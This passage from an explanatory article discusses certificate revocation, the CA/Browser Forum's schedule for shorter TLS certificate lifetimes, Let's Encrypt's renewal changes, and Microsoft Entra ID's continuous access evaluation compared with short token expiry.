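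Failing closed would stop that attack, but an outage at one authority could then block every site that uses its certificates. Website owners could choose this behaviour through an option called Must-Staple, which made supporting browsers reject the certificate if no status answer was attached to the connection. The site's own server fetched a recent answer signed by the authority and attached it, which avoided both the extra request and the privacy problem.

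A certificate with the Must-Staple option works only while every part of the system keeps supplying OCSP responses. When the hosting company WordPress VIP decided to stop attaching these responses, its *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) warned that browsers would reject any customer certificate with the option. The company found no active customers using one. Let's Encrypt has withdrawn the option (*Support for OCSP Must-Staple Now Disabled*).

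Designers can choose a different response for each kind of failure. Before issuing a certificate, an authority looks up whether the domain's owner has restricted which authorities may issue one. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, the authority may proceed after a failed lookup if the fault lies outside its own systems, it has retried the lookup, and the domain doesn't use signed records. If the domain does use them and the signature check fails, which could indicate tampering, the authority must not treat the failure as permission to issue.

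Expiry fails closed, and the browser can enforce it without contacting a server. The browser compares the certificate's last valid date with its own clock and warns the user if that date has passed. The ballot calls this enforcement "incredibly reliable", in contrast to revocation.

### The schedule for shorter lifetimes

The Forum adopted the ballot in April 2025. Of the 30 authorities that took part, 25 voted in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the four browser makers that took part, all voted in favour.

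The ballot shortens both the maximum lifetime of a certificate and the period in which an authority may reuse an earlier domain check. The last column adds these two limits to give the maximum age of the domain check behind a valid certificate.

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check | Oldest possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
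| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The reuse limit matters because a certificate authority can renew a certificate without re-verifying control of the domain. Under the old limits, someone could pass a domain check, sell the domain the next day, and more than a year later obtain a new certificate based on the old check. That certificate could remain valid until more than two years after the sale. From 2029, the maximum will be less than two months after the sale.

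Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen key. If a thief copies a key at a random moment and nobody notices, a 398-day certificate remains usable for another 199 days on average, and a 47-day certificate for about 24. This assumes the site uses each certificate until it expires and creates a new key when it renews. If the site keeps the same key, the stolen copy will also work with the next certificate.

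### Arguments about the schedule

The main argument for the schedule is that it limits harm from changes and mistakes even when revocation fails. The ballot adds that frequent renewal would make it easier to replace a cryptographic method if researchers found a weakness in it. It also notes that the 24-hour revocation rule already implies that a site can replace its certificate within a day. But it does not estimate how many attacks the shorter lifetimes would prevent, so the case for specifically 47 days rests on general reasoning.

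The main drawback of certificate expiry is outages, because visitors who heed the browser's warning can't reach a site whose certificate has expired. A DigiCert survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (2026), found that 34% of companies had had an outage caused by an expired certificate. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a 2025 report by the security company CyberArk, which found that 72% of organisations had had at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year. The second figure covers more kinds of failure. Both companies sell tools for managing certificates, and neither figure measures how many outages shorter certificate lifetimes will add.

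Suppose a company has 100 certificates and its staff miss 1% of renewals. With 398-day certificates, it would have about 92 renewals and about one outage a year, compared with about 780 renewals and about eight outages with 47-day certificates. To keep outages at about one a year with the shorter certificates, staff could miss only about 0.12% of renewals.

Software can do this more easily than people with calendar reminders. Automation also changes the cost of each check. If the old interval suited the old cost, and each renewal now costs about one seventieth as much, the formula for the best interval between checks gives one about one eighth as long.

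TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained, accepted that argument only partly. It called the final cut from 100 to 47 days "too drastic" in a voting statement reproduced in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. TWCA feared that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether. The risk is plausible because browsers warn users much more forcefully about an expired certificate than about an unencrypted site, so a site owner could get a milder warning by dropping encryption.

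Smaller organisations face the greatest difficulty, according to a sales executive at the certificate authority GlobalSign quoted in Help Net Security's *Certificate lifespans are shrinking and most organizations aren't ready* (2026). Large companies more often have specialist teams and budgets for the work. The executive recommends making an inventory of certificates first, because a company cannot automate renewing certificates it has forgotten.

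DigiCert also says that companies will have to carry out 40 times as many domain checks. That figure is the ratio of the old reuse limit, 398 days, to the new one, 10 days. A domain with one certificate would need a new check only at each renewal, which is about eight times as often as before. The 40-fold increase applies to domains for which a company requests new certificates at least every ten days.

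### What automated renewal requires

Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets out a faster schedule than the Forum requires. The default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in February 2028. The period for reusing a domain check will fall from 30 days to 10 and then to seven hours, at which point nearly every renewal will involve a new check.

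A renewal script can contain outdated assumptions about how long certificates last. A script that renews every 60 days has 30 days to spare with 90-day certificates but only 4 with 64-day certificates. With 45-day certificates, the site would have an expired certificate for 15 days out of every 60. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) advises owners to search their scripts for such numbers and to renew after about two thirds of the lifetime instead. For a 45-day certificate, this leaves about 15 days to retry a failed renewal or alert someone. Let's Encrypt can also tell compatible software when to renew, so the software doesn't need a fixed interval.

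Proving control of the domain is often the hardest part to automate, because the renewal software needs permission to change the website or its domain records. In October 2025, the Forum approved a method that lets the owner create one record and leave it in place. This makes frequent checks easier, but each check establishes less, because it confirms only that nobody has removed the record, and the applicant may no longer be able to edit the domain's records.

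### Six-day certificates

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered all its users certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. McPherrin (2026) presents them in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* as a way to depend less on revocation. The CA/Browser Forum's rules do not require authorities to revoke certificates this short-lived, since they will soon expire anyway. A thief who copied a key at a random moment could use the certificate for a little over three days on average.

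A site that renews a 160-hour certificate after two thirds of its lifetime would renew about 82 times a year, compared with six times for a 90-day certificate. It would have about 53 hours to repair a failed renewal, so a fault on a Friday evening could take the site down before staff returned on Monday. Let's Encrypt keeps the 160-hour certificates optional and has no plans to make them the default.

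Short-lived certificates are compulsory when the certificate identifies a server by its numerical internet address instead of a domain name. McPherrin explains that these addresses change hands more often than domain names, so they need more frequent checks. This is a rare case of an authority basing the expiry on how fast the labelled thing changes.

### Login sessions that respond to events

When an employee signs in to a company account, the login service checks their identity and issues an access token, which other services accept without repeating the check. The token is a stored classification with an expiry. Tokens from Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal range as 60 to 90 minutes.

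If an administrator discovers an attack and disables the employee's account, the attacker can't get a new token but can keep using the current one for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). A shorter token lifetime would reduce this time, but every service would then depend more on Entra ID being available to issue new tokens.

Continuous access evaluation, or CAE, adds an event trigger:

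1. A service such as Exchange, Microsoft's email system, subscribes to security events from Entra ID.
2. An administrator disables the account, and Entra ID notifies Exchange.
3. At the next request, Exchange rejects the token even though it has not expired, and directs the user's program back to Entra ID.
4. Entra ID checks the account again and refuses to issue a new token.

Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* lists five events that can trigger this process: someone deletes or disables the account, the password changes, the account starts requiring an extra sign-in step, an administrator revokes a token, or Entra ID detects a higher risk that an attacker has taken over the account. When a service receives a request, it can also check whether the request comes from an approved network, without needing a message from Entra ID.

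Because events can end a session early, Microsoft lets tokens last longer under Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). Its documentation gives a lifetime of 20 to 28 hours, according to Daily.Entra.News' *What changed on this day* (2025), which tracks changes to the text. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, agrees that a long-lived token is safer than a short-lived one if the service can cancel only the long-lived one. Critical events are meant to spread within minutes, though Graslie cautions that they can take longer.

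This argument holds only where the events arrive and the software acts on them. Some programs, including Office in a web browser, cannot handle the instruction to get a new token, so Microsoft sensibly leaves them on one-hour tokens. Services may also not respond to every event. In a May 2024 table, Microsoft listed SharePoint, its file-sharing service, as not responding to the event for higher user risk, although Exchange and Teams did.

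### Sharing events between companies

Microsoft controls both the login service and the services in that table, but many employees use one company's login to reach another company's payroll or sales software. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity, covers this case with its Shared Signals Framework. A receiver, such as the payroll service, sets up a stream of events from a transmitter, such as the login service. The transmitter signs each message so the receiver can confirm where it came from.

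A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, such as the end of a session or a change of password, but does not require a particular response. A receiver could end the session, ask the user to sign in again, or do nothing, so a company that buys compatible software still needs to find out what the software does with each event.

### When an event can replace a short expiry

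An event trigger works faster than expiry when somebody detects the change and the message arrives. If a thief steals a token and nobody notices, there may be no event, and the thief can use a 28-hour token for much longer than a one-hour token. The same happens if the message is lost.

Let *m* be the share of harmful changes for which no event arrives, *d* the delay when one does, and *L* the token's lifetime. If changes come at random moments in the token's life, a token remains usable after a change for an average of about

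(1 − m)·d + m·L/2

One-hour tokens with no event trigger remain usable for 30 minutes on average. The table gives the result for 28-hour tokens if events take five minutes to arrive.

| Changes with no event delivered | Average time a 28-hour token remains usable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 13 minutes |
| 3% | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 88 minutes |

Under these assumptions, longer tokens are safer only if events arrive for at least 97% of harmful changes. No published figure shows whether Microsoft's system achieves this. Combining events with one-hour tokens would keep the average at seven or eight minutes even if 10% of the events were missing, but would lose the stability that Microsoft wanted from longer tokens.

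The same comparison explains why certificates have moved the other way. Microsoft runs the login service, the main applications and many of the programs that connect to them, so it can make all of them respond to an event. On the web, a revocation must pass from a site's owner through one of many authorities to browsers made by other companies. If most revocations have no effect, *m* is close to one and the expiry date provides nearly all the protection.

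The two methods also fail in different ways. When someone misses a certificate renewal, the site stops working and its owner soon finds out. When an event goes missing, the session continues, and the service cannot tell whether a message was lost or nothing happened. The Shared Signals Framework therefore lets a receiver request a test message to check that the stream still works. If the test fails, the receiver could go back to accepting only tokens less than an hour old until the stream recovers. This would restore the protection of a short expiry without ending every session at once.
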